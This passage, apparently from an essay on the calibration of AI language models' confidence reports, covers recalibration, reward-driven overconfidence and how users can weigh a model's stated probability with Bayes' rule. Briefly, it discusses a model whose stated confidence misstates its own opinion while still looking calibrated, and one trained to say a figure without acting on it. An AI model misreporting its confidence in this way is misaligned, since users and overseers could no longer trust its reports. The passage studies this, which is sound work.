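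A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it is right on an unfamiliar kind of task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages. For five of them, higher confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or associated with more errors. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so if one model gave a user 90 per cent and another gave 70, the gap would reflect a difference between the models more than a difference in how likely their answers were to be right.

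At the other extreme of difficulty, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent probability of proving or disproving. It gave each a probability of success and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. These probabilities were of some use for ranking the problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had been assigned a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the probabilities had been assigned at random. This does not show that the probabilities were calibrated, because halving all of them would leave the ranking unchanged.

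Each of these results covers a class of questions that the testers chose. A model calibrated about portraits may be far from calibrated about interest rates, so none of the results establishes a general figure for the calibration of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it outputs a probability of 90 per cent, a statistician can recalibrate its reports by replacing every 90 with a 60. This requires a record of earlier reports and outcomes, and the assumption that new questions resemble the old ones.

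Recalibration can greatly improve a forecaster whose probabilities are on the right side of 50 per cent but too close to it. Turning the 80s into 100s and the 20s into 0s would reduce that forecaster's penalty from 0.04 to 0. But recalibration can't add information. If the model gave the same 90 per cent to a claim it had good grounds for and to a wild guess, both become 60.

Recalibration can also create incoherence. Suppose a model gives 90 per cent to a rate cut and 10 per cent to no cut. On other questions, claims it gave 90 per cent were true 60 per cent of the time, and claims it gave 10 per cent were true 20 per cent of the time. After recalibration, its probabilities are 60 per cent for a cut and 20 per cent for no cut, which add up to only 80 per cent.

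Dawid showed that a person cannot recalibrate their own forecasts in this way and remain coherent. He added that the dilemma would be harmless for a "constructed statistical system", such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use such a system tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions fail. Developers treat language models in much the same way. But the dilemma is harmless only if the system's numbers are kept separate from its users' opinions. If the numbers are the model's own degrees of belief, an outside correction replaces those beliefs without the model having revised them in response to evidence.

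The model's output is still 90 per cent after the correction. The corrected figure of 60 per cent is the statistician's estimate, not the model's. If the developer has built the correction into the product, 60 per cent is the product's output.

### Rewarding a model for calibration

Developers can change the model itself so that it reports 60, but its calibration depends partly on how they train it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model to predict given texts tends to make its confidence calibrated, while training it to maximise a reward tends to make it overconfident.

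A simple case shows how that could happen. On questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent. A model gives A with probability q and otherwise gives B. If it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at q = 1. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100 per cent, although A is right only 60 per cent of the time. The logarithmic loss of pretraining would instead have left q at 0.6.

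To avoid this, a developer can have the model report a confidence with each answer and subtract a quadratic penalty from its reward. The model then does best to report how often it is right across the cases its processing doesn't distinguish. Suppose half the questions are on familiar subjects, where it is right 90 per cent of the time, and half are on unfamiliar ones, where it is right 40 per cent of the time. If its processing doesn't distinguish the two kinds, its best report is 65 per cent for every question, with an average penalty of 0.23. If its processing does distinguish them, it can report 90 per cent for familiar subjects and 40 per cent for unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average penalty to 0.17.

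The resulting number is close to the statistical reading of a reported probability. It is the share of right answers among training cases that the network processes alike. De Finetti objected to statistics about single events because somebody has to choose the class of cases to count. Here nobody deliberately chooses the class, because training has shaped which cases the network treats as similar.

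The number could also be a belief. A doctor's sense of how often she is right about rashes also comes from past cases that she groups together without noticing. But training may change only what the model says. Suppose a reward for calibration lowers a model's stated confidence from 90 to 60 per cent. A tester can offer it bets on the same answers, in separate contexts, before and after the training. A bet that gains 1 point or loses 3 is worth accepting at 90 per cent but not at 60. If the model accepts it both times, it has learned to say 60 per cent without acting on it.

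### Imitating a calibrated person

Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a calibrated model may only be imitating a calibrated person. They wrote that calibration is "compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty" (quoted in Keeling and Street). Suppose the training text contains the forecasts of an excellent meteorologist. A model that predicts what she would write will give a 70 per cent chance of rain when she would, and its record will be as good as hers. If the model also had its own opinion and was 95 per cent sure of rain, its forecast would misstate that opinion, but its record would still be calibrated.

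We can test for such imitation by asking a model about matters on which no person in the training text could have been calibrated, especially the model's own mistakes. A language model may fail at multiplications a schoolchild could do but succeed at some that few adults would attempt. If its confidence follows this pattern, the model can't be copying a human expert's confidence. It might still be reporting a learned statistic about itself, so the test can count against imitation without establishing belief.

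### Treating a report as evidence

A user can use a report well without settling any of this. On the personalist account, the user has a degree of belief before consulting the system, and the report is more evidence, like a dark cloud or a friend's remark. To weigh that evidence, the user needs an opinion about how often the system would give that report if the claim were true, and how often if it were false.

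Suppose a user believes to degree 0.3 that the central bank will cut its rate, and the system answers "80 per cent". From its record, she judges that it gives this answer for 60 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones. By Bayes' rule her new degree of belief should be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.25} = 0.72$$

If 30 of 100 such claims are true, the system will assign a probability of 80 per cent to 18 of the true ones and 7 of the false ones. So 18 of those 25 claims, or 72 per cent, will be true.

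The system may still be perfectly calibrated. If 40 per cent of the claims in its record were true, it said "80 per cent" about 24 true claims and 6 false ones in every 100, and 24 out of 30 is exactly 80 per cent. The user ends up at 0.72 because she started out more doubtful about this claim than the record warrants for a typical one. Someone who started at 0.4 would end up at 0.8, the system's own figure.

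The calculation also works for badly calibrated systems. Suppose the system assigned 80 per cent to 10 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. An assignment of 80 per cent would then be evidence against a claim, and the same user should lower her probability for it from 0.3 to 0.07.

How much a second report adds depends on how independent it is of the first. If a second system with the same record also gives "80 per cent", and the two make their mistakes independently, the user should raise her probability from 0.72 to 0.94. If the second system merely repeats the first, she should stay at 0.72. Systems trained on much the same text fall somewhere in between. Asking one model again in a fresh context may add almost nothing, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer nearly every time.

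The same caution applies to evidence the user already has. If she reached 0.3 after reading an article about inflation, and the system based its answer on the same article, she learns from its report only how the system weighed evidence she has already taken into account.

### When to defer to the system

Deferring outright means adopting whatever number the system reports. As a condition on the user's degrees of belief before she hears the report, it is

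$$P(A \mid \text{the system reports } x) = x$$

for every x. The Principal Principle has the same form, with the chance in place of the report. So does the Reflection Principle, which tells people to defer to their own future opinions.

The user is justified in deferring to the system's probability when she regards the claim as typical of a class in which the system has been calibrated, and she has no relevant evidence that the system lacks. A person who asks about the central bank of a country she knows nothing about meets these conditions. An employee of that bank has evidence the system lacks, as does someone who has read this morning's inflation figures and consults a model that can't search the news. They should start from what they know and treat the system's probability as evidence.

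How the claims were selected also matters. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave probabilities for conjectures it had picked itself. Even a perfect record on those would not justify deferring to it about a conjecture picked by a mathematician, because its selection might have left out the problems on which its confidence was least reliable.

Deference also fails when the user can foresee a malfunction, as when a man expects that he will feel fit to drive after drinking. Van Fraassen (1995) uses the story of Ulysses and the Sirens to discuss the same objection to the Reflection Principle. Language models give users a similar reason for caution, since mentioning a hunch can change the answer. A user who does this and then defers to the answer may be treating part of her own hunch as independent advice.

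None of these judgements depends on whether the system believes anything. The user in the example should assign the claim a probability of 0.72 whether the system has an opinion about the central bank, imitates an economist who has one, or finds its figure in a table, because the calculation uses only how often the system gives that report for true claims and for false ones. The 0.72 is the user's degree of belief in Ramsey's and de Finetti's sense.
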